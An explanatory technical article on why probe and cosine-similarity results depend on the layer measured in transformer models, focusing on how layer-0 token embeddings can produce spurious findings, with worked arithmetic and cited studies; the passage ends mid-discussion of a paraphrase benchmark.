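# How the choice of layer affects probe and cosine results in transformer models, and how layer-0 embeddings produce spurious findings

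## What is layer 0, and what can a measurement there see?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers that revise them in turn. To learn what a model represents, researchers often study these intermediate vectors, called activations, rather than the model's answers. They have two tools for this that take little compute. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a review or the latitude of a city, from the activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the probe succeeds, or if related texts have a high cosine similarity, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property.

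Probe and cosine results both depend on the layer being measured. Layer 0 is the token embeddings that enter the first block of the network, before any attention or feed-forward computation. At that point the model has only looked up each piece of the text in a table, but a probe can already succeed. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a probe to tell positive from negative adjectives in short template sentences, using the activations of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The probe classified every held-out example correctly at layer 0. Before interpreting any probe or cosine result, researchers therefore need to establish whether it describes the words of the input or what the network computed from them.

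### From a sentence to the residual stream

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Google's language model of that name, uses the sentence "he likes playing" in an illustration. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 in BERT's case. The three words become four tokens: "he", "likes", "play" and "##ing", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Each token has a number that picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. In the smaller of the two main BERT models, each row holds 768 values, so the lookup turns the sentence into four vectors of that length. The row for "play" is the same whether the text is about a child, a violin or a theatre.

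These vectors enter the first block. A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "##ing" can afterwards contain something about "he". The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector it reads. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For one token position:

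h_L = h_0 + b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L

Here h_0 is the vector at layer 0, b_1 is what the first block adds (its attention output plus its feed-forward output), and h_L is the vector after L blocks. For example, with two-value vectors instead of 768-value ones, if h_0 is (2, 1) and the first two blocks add (0, 1) and (−1, 2), then h_2 is (1, 4).

In this formula, h_0 is still a term in the sum at every later layer, so a measurement at layer 20 may be picking up the token's unchanged table entry. But a block can also write something that cancels what is there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, reading a piece of information and writing out its negative. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Researchers trained probes on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to recover a token and its neighbours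 from the vector at one position. At the last token of a name, the probes could no longer recover the preceding tokens or the token itself. The researchers found no such loss at other tokens.

The plain sum is also not exact for every transformer. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a step called layer normalisation rescales the vector after each addition, so h_0 reaches later blocks only in rescaled form. BERT follows that design. In the models Elhage and colleagues have in mind, each layer normalises only the copy it reads, so the stream itself remains a plain sum.

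### What layer 0 contains in different models

Layer 0 always comes before the first block, but its contents vary by architecture. Attention alone ignores word order, so the original transformer adds a positional encoding to each token embedding. This encoding is a vector of sines and cosines that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. BERT adds a learned position embedding and a segment embedding that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two sentences. Many newer models, including the Llama and Gemma families, encode position in the attention step instead, so their h_0 is only the token's row of the embedding table. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) defines the initial residual stream the same way.

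*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in the different sentences where it occurs. The value is 1 when the word has the same vector in every sentence. This was the result at the input layer of ELMo, an older, non-transformer model whose input layer uses neither context nor position. If a model adds position vectors at layer 0, two occurrences of "dog" at different positions get slightly different vectors, so self-similarity drops below 1 even though the model has not yet used any neighbouring words.

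Where h_0 is the table row alone, it closely resembles a static word embedding, a fixed vector for each word that a method such as word2vec or GloVe learns from counts or predictions of which words occur together. The surrounding sentence does not change this vector, so, as Ethayarajh points out, all the senses of an ambiguous word share it. Static methods usually work with whole words where a language model uses tokens, and a language model learns its table together with all its other weights, but both produce a table of fixed vectors. Researchers can therefore run the same test on static embeddings, without a transformer. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) did this and reproduced much of the evidence that others had taken to show representations of place, time, pain and emotion inside language models.

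Papers also number the layers differently. Ethayarajh counts the input layer as layer 0 because it contains no context and so makes a useful baseline for the rest. The first block's output is then layer 1, and a model has one more measuring point than it has blocks, so Leung's 26-layer Gemma model has 27 points. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* numbers the embedding layer −1, and layer 0 comes after it. Other papers leave the embeddings out and start from the first block's output as layer 1, so their "all layers" does not include layer 0. A difference of one layer matters more here than in the middle of the stack, because the model has already run attention once by the end of the first block, and a probe that succeeds there may be using the surrounding words.

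According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation of a widely used library for running these models, the list of hidden states begins with the output of the embeddings and then has one entry per layer. Entry 0 is therefore layer 0 in Ethayarajh's sense. A researcher who instead numbers the blocks from zero will be off by one. Hugging Face also warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, so the last point of a plot may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

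### Probes, cosine similarity and layer sweeps

A probe is a separate model, usually a linear one, that researchers train on activations while the language model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property the standard choice is logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(x · w)

The activation is x, and w is a list of learned weights, one for each value in x. Multiplying and adding gives a single score, and the function σ squeezes that score into a probability between 0 and 1. For quantities, researchers use linear regression. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), a much-discussed study of whether Llama-2 models encode geography and dates, the probe is a matrix W that minimises

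‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the activation for one name and each row of Y the true latitude and longitude (or the date). The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit noise, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. In either case the score that counts is the one on examples that the probe did not see in training.

Cosine similarity needs no training. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

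cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Cosine doesn't depend on length, so replacing b with (40, 30) still gives 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. In many layers, the activations all point in broadly similar directions (researchers call this anisotropy), so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine.

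A layer sweep repeats the same measurement at every layer and plots the results against depth. A probe sweep trains a new probe at each layer on the same examples and scores them all on the same test set, while a cosine sweep compares the same pairs of texts at each layer. Layer 0 is the first point on the curve, and what it can show depends on one more choice, which papers sometimes mention only in passing.

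### Three readouts and what they hold at layer 0

The model produces one vector per token, but a probe or a cosine usually needs one vector per text, so the researcher has to reduce the token vectors to a single vector.

Mean pooling averages the token vectors. At layer 0 these are rows of the embedding table, and their average (the input mean) ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical vectors. If the model adds position vectors and does not normalise each sum before averaging, the result is the average token vector plus the average position vector. The average position vector depends only on the number of tokens, so it adds information about the text's length but none about its word order.

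A linear probe on such an average turns out to be something quite simple. The score of an average is the average of the scores:

w · (h_0,1 + … + h_0,n)/n = (w · h_0,1 + … + w · h_0,n)/n

In a model whose h_0 is only the token's row in the embedding table, the probe therefore works as a weighted word list, giving each vocabulary item one fixed score and averaging the scores over the text. For example, "not" gets the same score before "terrible" as before "wonderful".

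The words in a text can still carry a lot of information without their order. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) built a vector for each of many emotions from the activations of a 46-layer Gemma model on 205,200 stories. It then repeated the construction at layer 0, averaging each story's input embeddings from the 50th token onward. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 before any layer had run, the same as the cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) above. Shuffling the tokens within each story from the 50th onward would not change this result.

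The last-token readout takes the vector at the final position. Researchers favor it for models that read from left to right, because only the final token can draw on the whole text. At layer 0, it has not yet drawn on any other token, so the vector is just that token's embedding. If every prompt in the dataset ends with the same token, such as a full stop or the marker that closes the user's turn in a chat, every prompt has the same layer-0 vector, apart from a position term in models that add one. Without that term, the cosine between any two prompts is exactly 1, and a probe can do no better than guess the more common answer. The same problem affects the first token in BERT. Every input starts with a special classification token, whose final vector Devlin and colleagues use to represent the whole sequence, and its layer-0 vector is the same for every text.

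When every prompt ends in the same token, a chance-level last-token score at layer 0 doesn't show that the words alone are insufficient to predict the answer, because the probe has no access to the earlier words. A block or two later, attention has begun to copy them to the final position, and accuracy may rise for that reason alone. Mean pooling on the same prompts might have given a high score already at layer 0. If the prompts end in different words, the last-token readout at layer 0 contains the last word or a piece of it. In a set of true and false statements where the false ones tend to end in rarer words, that could be enough to beat chance.

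Researchers usually read the vector at the last token of a name. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* ran the name of each place or person through the model, sometimes after a short prompt, and saved the residual stream at that token for every layer. Many names span several tokens, and at layer 0 this vector represents only the last one. For "Star Wars", an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, it represents "Wars". If the tokenizer keeps "York" as one token, the vector represents "York" for both New York and Cape York, at the northern tip of Queensland, so a probe that predicts latitude has to give both places the same answer.

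The last token of a name can still carry information about location. An ending like "-grad" or "-shire" narrows down the region, and "Angeles" follows "Los" so reliably that its embedding alone is enough to guess the missing half. Still, a layer-0 score read from the last token will often understate what the words of the name contain. When the score then rises over the first few layers, part of the rise may come from the network combining "New" and "York", which is real computation but much less than building a map. Averaging the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in the name would include "New" in the comparison from layer 0.

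## Why can a probe succeed before the network has computed anything?

A linear probe on averaged layer-0 vectors gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores, so it can predict any property that roughly adds up over the words of a text. Researchers probe for many properties of this kind. For example, positive reviews contain more positive words than negative reviews do, and recipes contain more food words than court rulings do. The probe can detect both differences from the embeddings alone.

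A classifier normally has a constant b alongside its weights. With it, the probe predicts "positive" when

w · (h_0,1 + … + h_0,n)/n + b > 0

Multiplying by n, the number of tokens, doesn't change which side of zero the result is on, so the condition becomes

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n > 0, with s_i = w · h_0,i + b

If layer 0 contains only each token's row of the embedding table, the probe adds up one fixed score per token and checks whether the total is above zero. Suppose "dull" scores −2, "superb" scores +3 and every other word scores 0. Then "the plot was dull but the acting was superb" and "the plot was superb but the acting was dull" both total +1. The probe correctly classifies both reviews as positive without any information about whether the plot or the acting was dull.

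It can't choose these scores freely, though. BERT's table has 30,000 rows, while a probe on its layer-0 vectors has 768 weights and a constant with which to score them all. Two tokens with similar vectors therefore have to get similar scores. For tokens a and b,

|s_a − s_b| = |w · (h_a − h_b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h_a − h_b‖

The probe's scores for two vectors can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between them. This restricts the probe, but it also lets the probe score words that were not in its training data.

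### Why unseen words don't block the shortcut

A probe can correctly classify words it was never trained on from their embeddings alone. The common precaution of keeping the test prompts' sentiment words out of the training prompts therefore rules out only the memorisation of individual words. Suppose the training data contain "wonderful" at (2, 1) and "terrible" at (−2, 1), and the probe learns w = (1, 0) and b = 0. If the embedding table has "glorious" at (1.8, 1.3), the probe gives it a score of 1.8 and correctly predicts "positive", although it has never had a label for that word.

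Leung took this precaution in a sentiment experiment published on his blog in June 2026. He used 144 training prompts and 48 held-out prompts, half of them positive and half negative, and trained a probe on mean-pooled vectors at every layer. Held-out accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there until the deepest layers, where it fell to about 0.96–0.98, or one or two mistakes on 48 prompts. In a fixed template, the other words contribute about the same total to the mean whichever adjective fills the gap, so the layer-0 probe was in effect classifying prompts by a single adjective's row in the embedding table.

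Leung also retrained the probes on shuffled labels and subtracted their accuracy from the real accuracy, a difference known as selectivity. It peaked at 0.73 at layer 3, where real accuracy was 1.000, so the shuffled-label probe must have been right only about 27% of the time. On balanced data, a probe that has learned nothing should be right about half the time, which would give a selectivity of 0.5. Some of the 0.73 therefore probably comes from an unlucky shuffle on a small test set. The control makes it unlikely that the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels, but it can't distinguish information in the embedding table from information the network added, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both.

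*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that the embedding table itself separates positive from negative words. The paper used a clustering algorithm, which needs no labels, to divide the vectors of adjectives in a film-review template into two groups. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the two groups matched positive and negative sentiment. The same division correctly sorted 100% of held-out adjectives and 83.3% of verbs such as "loved" and "hated". The test sets were evidently tiny, because all the accuracies for adjectives and verbs are multiples of one twelfth, so the gap between 83.3% and 100% may reflect only two words.

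But in sentences about a traveller who walked somewhere cheerfully or gloomily, the adjective-based division sorted the adverbs no better than chance at layer 0. It reached 84.2% accuracy at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and 94.7% at layer 11 of the larger GPT-2 medium. A test on unseen words is easier when those words are also adjectives, because they lie close to the training adjectives. The failure on adverbs at layer 0 doesn't show that their rows in the embedding table lack sentiment, because a probe trained on adverbs might have found it in another direction.

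Properties can also be readable this early in ordinary, untemplated text. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models on ordinary sentences in six languages, predicting each word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For English, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9–1.0 at every depth, well above their accuracy on random labels for the same words. Accuracy for the base form started at 0.8–1.0 and fell in later layers. An ending such as "-ed" is part of the word, so a model needs little or no context to make it readable, and accuracy for inflection stays nearly flat across layers, as it did for Leung's adjectives.

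### Negation: a label that no word list can get right

Leung's second experiment used a label that depends on two words together. Each prompt has a positive or negative adjective, with or without a negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" count as negative, so the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the adjective's sentiment and the negation. The labels follow this rule even though "not terrible" is weak praise at best in everyday English.

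No word-by-word score can classify all four cases correctly. Take "The film was wonderful" and its three variants. Let k be the total score of "The film was", and let p, q and n be the scores of "wonderful", "terrible" and "not". The probe needs

- wonderful: k + p > 0
- not terrible: k + n + q > 0
- terrible: k + q < 0
- not wonderful: k + n + p < 0

Adding the two positive cases gives 2k + n + p + q > 0. Adding the two negative cases gives 2k + n + p + q < 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores fits all four cases.

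The sentences with "not" are longer, but this doesn't remove the contradiction, because the probe compares the total with zero whatever the length. If an adjective spans several tokens, p or q is their combined score. In a model that adds position vectors at layer 0, length also adds a term to the total. As long as the two adjectives have the same number of tokens, that term enters both sums equally and the contradiction remains.

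A word list can still get three of the four right. With k = 0, p = 1, q = −1 and n = −2, the totals are 1 for "wonderful", −1 for "not wonderful", −1 for "terrible" and −3 for "not terrible". Only the last has the wrong sign. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, this probe would have an accuracy of 0.75.

Leung trained a layer-0 probe on 192 prompts, and it scored 0.500, or chance, on 64 held-out prompts. A separate baseline using only token identities also scored at chance. The probe's score is an empirical result. Leung presents it as expected of a model that provably cannot represent XOR, but the proof rules out only a perfect score.

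That result is unsurprising given how logistic regression is trained. The loss for each sentence is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. With the totals above, the loss is 0.31 for each of the three correctly classified sentences and 3.05 for the wrong one, or 3.99 in total. A probe that gives every sentence a score of 0, and so a probability of one half, has a total loss of only 4 × 0.69 = 2.77. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, training favours this useless probe over the one that is right three times out of four. If "not terrible" sentences were rare in the training data, training could favour the more accurate probe instead. A layer-0 score of 0.7 on a negation task would then not show that the network had combined the two words.

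After layer 0 the accuracy climbed. The bottom row converts Leung's figures into numbers of prompts.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| Correct out of 64 | 32 | 38 | 41 | 36 | 47 | 56 | 62 | 63 | 64 |

The probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the rest of the network, and Leung describes the shuffled-label control as near chance throughout. Guessing on 64 prompts would typically give 32 correct answers, plus or minus 4. The prompts also share templates and adjectives, so the results are less independent than 64 coin tosses. The bumps at layers 1 to 3 therefore mean little, but the rise from layer 4 onward is hard to explain by chance.

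These results come from one researcher's blog post and cover one small model and a few hundred template sentences, so they don't establish at what depth language models in general handle negation. The comparison between the two experiments is more useful than either curve alone. Both reach 1.000 with the same model and method, and only the layer-0 score shows that the sentiment probe could have succeeded without the network's computation.

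Even the second curve does not show that the model works out the sentiment of the whole phrase. In a comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one reader suggests how an XOR could become readable by accident. Write a = 1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one, and g = 1 without negation and −1 with it. The label is then a × g. If the network represented the two facts separately, the activation would be aA + gG for some directions A and G, and the proof above would apply. But if it represents negation slightly differently depending on the adjective, the activation becomes

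x = aA + gG + agD

and a probe that points along D can read the label, even if D is small. The commenter's example is attention heads that carry both pieces of information and have less capacity for one when they are also moving the other. A perfect score at layer 8 is compatible with a side effect of this kind, which the model itself might never use.

Tigges and colleagues have evidence that fits this explanation less well, though it comes from GPT-2 small. They fitted a sentiment direction to ordinary adjectives, rather than training a new probe on negated phrases, and tracked how negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", moved along it. Between layers 1 and 10, the negated word moved to the opposite side of the average in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on which of five methods produced the direction. So negated negative words ended up on the same side as plain positive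 ones, which an arbitrary extra direction D would not explain.

They also traced part of the mechanism for one phrase. A neuron in the fourth block is active on "hesitate" when it follows a negation. This is partly because of an attention head in the second block, which attends from "hesitate" to the word before it if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". The researchers call such examples anecdotal.

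Their paper also suggests that one can rule out the embedding table by measuring at a token with no sentiment of its own. Every comma has the same table row, so any sentiment at a comma must have come from other tokens. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model, the researchers removed the sentiment direction only at the commas in film reviews. Accuracy fell by 18% on reviews that the model had previously classified correctly. This drop shows that the model was using the sentiment stored at the commas, which a probe result alone would not show.

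### What the embedding table learns from word counts

Training has already shaped every row of the embedding table when the network receives an input. Static word embeddings have simpler mathematics, so they are a good starting point for explaining why "glorious" ends up near "wonderful".

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

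M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the individual words. If two words occur together as often as expected by chance, M_ij is 0. If they do so four times as often, M_ij is 3/2.5 = 1.2 (the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39). Earlier work showed that training word2vec roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match these values, so that w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij. Words that appear near the same other words have similar rows in M, so they get similar vectors even if they rarely occur together.

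Some of these patterns have a recognisable shape, such as the circle that researchers find when they plot the months. In Wikipedia text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are. Placing month number m at the point (cos 30m°, sin 30m°) on a circle reproduces this, because the dot product of two months then depends only on the gap between them. It equals the cosine of 30° times the gap, which is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart. One circle doesn't match the counts exactly, so the embedding adds smaller waves that repeat two, three or more times a year, but its two largest components still form the circle.

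Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Its slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other, putting the years in order, and the faster waves add ripples. When Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on English Wikipedia, the years followed the predicted curves. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers far more heavily than the years around them.

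Places vary in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues modelled the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between them. The largest components of the resulting vectors vary slowly across the country, and embeddings trained on real text showed similar patterns. The vectors form a curved sheet on which neighbouring states lie close together.

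These waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate from word vectors alone, as published probes have done from language models. The probe only has to combine the waves into something close to a straight line, as a Fourier series does with sines and cosines. For evenly spaced points, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe with r components shrinks at least about as fast as 1/r in one dimension and 1/√r in two. At these rates, halving the error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

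Removing the obvious clues doesn't necessarily destroy the structure. The researchers erased the information about how often months occur with other months, and the circle still came out in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also go with particular times of year, and each month's associations with such words are enough to place it on the circle. The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't help. It is therefore hard to keep this structure out of the embedding table by filtering the training text, since a probe may be using thousands of indirect associations that nobody thought to remove.

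Sentiment is closer to a two-way distinction than to a circle or a map. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) covers this case with a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute affects the word's context independently. Karkada and colleagues build on it. For one attribute, write a = 1 if word i has it and −1 if not, and b likewise for word j. The attribute multiplies how often the two words occur together by (1 + s·a·b), where s is its strength. Taking the logarithm turns this into

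log(1 + s·a·b) = α + β·a·b

With s = 0.2, words that agree on the attribute occur together 1.2 times as often as they otherwise would, words that disagree occur together 0.8 times as often, and β is about 0.2. The embedding can match the second term by giving every word one extra coordinate, √β for words with the attribute and −√β for the rest. A linear probe needs only that coordinate to identify the attribute. The papers' examples are attributes like gender and number, but sentiment also gets a coordinate if positive and negative words affect their contexts in a similar way.

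That coordinate can be small compared with what two words have in common. If "wonderful" were (3, 3, 1) and "terrible" were (3, 3, −1), their cosine would be 17/19, or about 0.89, but a probe that reads the third coordinate would separate them perfectly. Cosine and probe results at layer 0 can therefore look contradictory even when both are correct.

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word2vec-type embeddings, not for the embedding table inside a language model. They found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, but measured them after the transformer blocks rather than at layer 0. Direct evidence about layer 0 in language models has to come from measurements like those of Leung and of Tigges and colleagues.

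Tokenization also limits what a probe can read at layer 0. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into digits, so at layer 0 the last-token vector is the same for "1776" and "1976", and the mean-pooled vector is the same for "1735" and "1375". A timeline in the word vectors for whole years may therefore be missing from layer 0 of a language model and appear only after attention has combined the digits.

The embedding table can't use context to tell which meaning of a word is intended. "May" is both a month and a common verb, so its static vector lies off the circle that the other months form. When the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the month names on their own, "May" stayed off the circle at every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved toward the circle through the layers.

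## Why do early layers rate texts with shared words as similar?

At layer 0, the cosine between two mean-pooled texts depends mostly on how many tokens they share. Two sentences with nearly the same words get a high cosine even if they mean different things, while a paraphrase in different words gets a lower one. Later layers add to these vectors rather than replacing them, so shared words still raise the cosine after the first block.

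### Counting shared tokens

Take two texts of n tokens each, with no token repeated within a text and k tokens in common. Suppose that every embedding has length r and that the embeddings of different tokens are at right angles. Write u and v for the two averages. Multiplying out u · v gives n² products, one for each pairing of a token from the first text with a token from the second. Only the k pairings of a token with itself are non-zero, and each equals r², so

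u · v = k r²/n²

Pairing a text with itself gives n matches instead of k, so u · u and v · v both equal r²/n. The cosine is then

cos(u, v) = (k r²/n²) / (r²/n) = k/n

With n = 10, a paraphrase that shares 3 tokens with the original has a cosine of 0.3, while a sentence with a different meaning that shares 9 tokens has a cosine of 0.9.

In a real embedding table, different tokens are rarely at exact right angles. If any two different tokens have a cosine of c, the other n² − k pairings each contribute c r² instead of 0, and the formula becomes

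cos(u, v) = (k + (n² − k)c) / (n + (n² − n)c)

| Shared tokens out of 10 | Cosine if c = 0 | Cosine if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If different tokens have a cosine of 0.1, averaging their vectors gives two texts with no token in common a cosine of 0.53. This happens because averaging keeps whatever all the vectors share and cancels much of what distinguishes them. The order of the rows doesn't change, but the gap between the paraphrase and the near-copy shrinks from 0.60 to 0.28. The effect is stronger for longer texts, and two 100-token texts with no shared tokens would have a cosine of 0.92.

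Synonyms could in principle raise the paraphrase's score. Suppose each of its 7 new tokens is a synonym of one token in the original, with a cosine of s between their embeddings, while all other pairs of different tokens still have a cosine of 0. The paraphrase then scores (3 + 7s)/10. To reach the near-copy's 0.9, s would have to be 6/7, or about 0.86, which is close to the cosine of 1 between two copies of the same word.

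Measurements of real embedding tables fall well short of that. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences containing either the same word or different words, used in either the same sense or different senses. "Bank" in a sentence about money and "bank" in one about a river share the word only, while synonyms share the meaning only. The researchers summarised the average cosines in a ratio:

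R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A positive R means that a shared word makes two activations more alike than a shared meaning does. In the embedding table, a word has one row for all its senses, so the two same-word averages should be about equal. If so, 1 − R measures where the cosine of synonyms falls between that of unrelated words (0%) and that of identical words (100%). The table values of R ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across eight models, which puts synonyms at only 11% to 29%, well short of the 86% that the paraphrase above would need.

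Sentence-level results fit the same arithmetic. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) replaced noun compounds with other expressions and found a moderate to strong correlation between the share of words two sentences had in common and their cosine similarity. The natural English sentences averaged 23.4 words and overlapped by more than 91%, about what changing two words would leave. The artificial five-word sentences overlapped by just over 60% and had lower similarities. The correlation seemed weaker in models that use context than in static embeddings, but overlap was still the main influence on similarity in both.

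### How token identity reaches later layers

How much the layer-0 term in the residual stream affects a later cosine depends on its length relative to everything the blocks have added. Write c_0 for the cosine between two texts' pooled embeddings and c_b for the cosine between their pooled additions. If the additions are m times as long as the embeddings and at right angles to them, then

cos = (c_0 + m² c_b) / (1 + m²)

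Suppose the blocks compute something close to meaning, so that the vectors they add have a cosine of 0.8 for the paraphrase and 0.2 for the near-copy. The embeddings still have cosines of 0.3 for the paraphrase and 0.9 for the near-copy. When the added vectors are half as long as the embeddings, the near-copy scores 0.76 overall and the paraphrase 0.40. At equal length, both pairs score 0.55. When the added vectors are twice as long, the paraphrase scores 0.70 and the near-copy 0.34. Early layers can therefore give texts with shared words a higher cosine even when every block adds the right information.

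In BERT, the original token can be identified from its hidden vector through many layers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ran 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset through the model and tried to match each vector to the nearest input embedding in the same text. Without any training, this worked well up to layer 4 and then steadily less well. With a trained linear map from hidden vectors back to embeddings, they could still identify 93% of tokens at the last layer. The task was fairly easy, since each text had on average only 58 tokens to choose from and the map could also use any trace of BERT's position embeddings.

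Brunner and colleagues also estimated how strongly each hidden vector responds to small changes in each input token. The input token at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. So a token can stay identifiable even when its vector depends mostly on other tokens.

More recent models similarly keep information about a token's own word in the residual stream, while attention mostly brings in information about other words. When Li and Subramani predicted a word's base form from the residual stream in the middle layers, accuracy stayed around 0.6–0.9. It dropped to about 0.2–0.4 when they used only the attention outputs.

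The blocks also produce new activations that depend on the word. Ait Hou and Hwa took their later measurements from neurons inside the feed-forward layers, whose outputs do not copy the embedding. The table shows R for three models, with the embedding table as the baseline.

| Model | Embedding table | First block | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
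| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Ait Hou and Hwa found that a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning at every layer of the models they tested. They argue that the effect is not merely inherited from the embeddings, because overlap in the first block exceeds the embedding baseline. It does so in the six left-to-right models they compared, though by only 0.02 in GPT-2, but it falls below the baseline in BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions. In later layers, all the values in the table are lower than those of the embeddings, which would also be expected if the effect were inherited and then faded. The rise in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.26 to 0.48 is harder to explain that way.

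### What an average over layers hides

Some papers report one cosine per pair of texts, averaged over all layers. This average can reflect mainly the early layers. For example, suppose a model has ten measuring points. At the first four, the near-copy scores 0.95 and the paraphrase 0.67. At the other six, the near-copy scores 0.65 and the paraphrase 0.80. The near-copy has the higher average, 0.77 compared with 0.75, because the gap at the first four points is larger, even though the paraphrase scores higher at the other six. Anisotropy can also make the typical cosine differ between layers, which gives some layers more influence on the average than others.

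Ait Hou and Hwa average cosines over layers for each of nine models. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average was 0.117 for sentences that shared only a word and 0.076 for sentences that shared only a meaning. Their layer-by-layer results for the other models support the direction of this difference, but an average is a less reliable guide to its size. In GPT-2, the mean of R over the twelve layers is 0.48, but R is below that in eight of them. A researcher who used this mean for the last layer, where R is 0.29, would overestimate the influence of shared words.

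Paraphrases can also become more alike with depth without an average showing it. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared English paraphrases using their last three tokens. Similarity was low in the early layers, where the different wording still dominated, and high in the central ones. For randomly paired sentences, it stayed at 0 throughout. Beating random pairs doesn't show that a paraphrase would score higher than a sentence with nearly the same words and a different meaning, which would have to be tested directly.

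### Paraphrases against near-copies

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at every block of six models in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each test triplet contains an anchor, a paraphrase and a lexical distractor that reuses much of the anchor's wording but changes the meaning. In one triplet, the anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table", and in the distractor the boxes are closed.

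If every word were one token with a layer-0 embedding at right angles to the others, two texts of n and m words that share k words would have a cosine of k/√(nm). The anchor and the distractor in this triplet have nine words each and share eight, so their cosine would be 8/9, or 0.89. The paraphrase has eleven words and shares six with the anchor, which gives 6/√99, or 0.60.

For each layer ℓ, the researchers reduced every text to one vector, by mean pooling or by taking the last token, and scaled it to length 1. They then measured the distance d_ℓ between each pair. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, so the smallest distance always belongs to the highest cosine. The success rate is the share of triplets in which the anchor a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor d:

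SR_ℓ = (1/N) Σ 1[ d_ℓ(a, p) < min{ d_ℓ(a, d), d_ℓ(p, d) } ]

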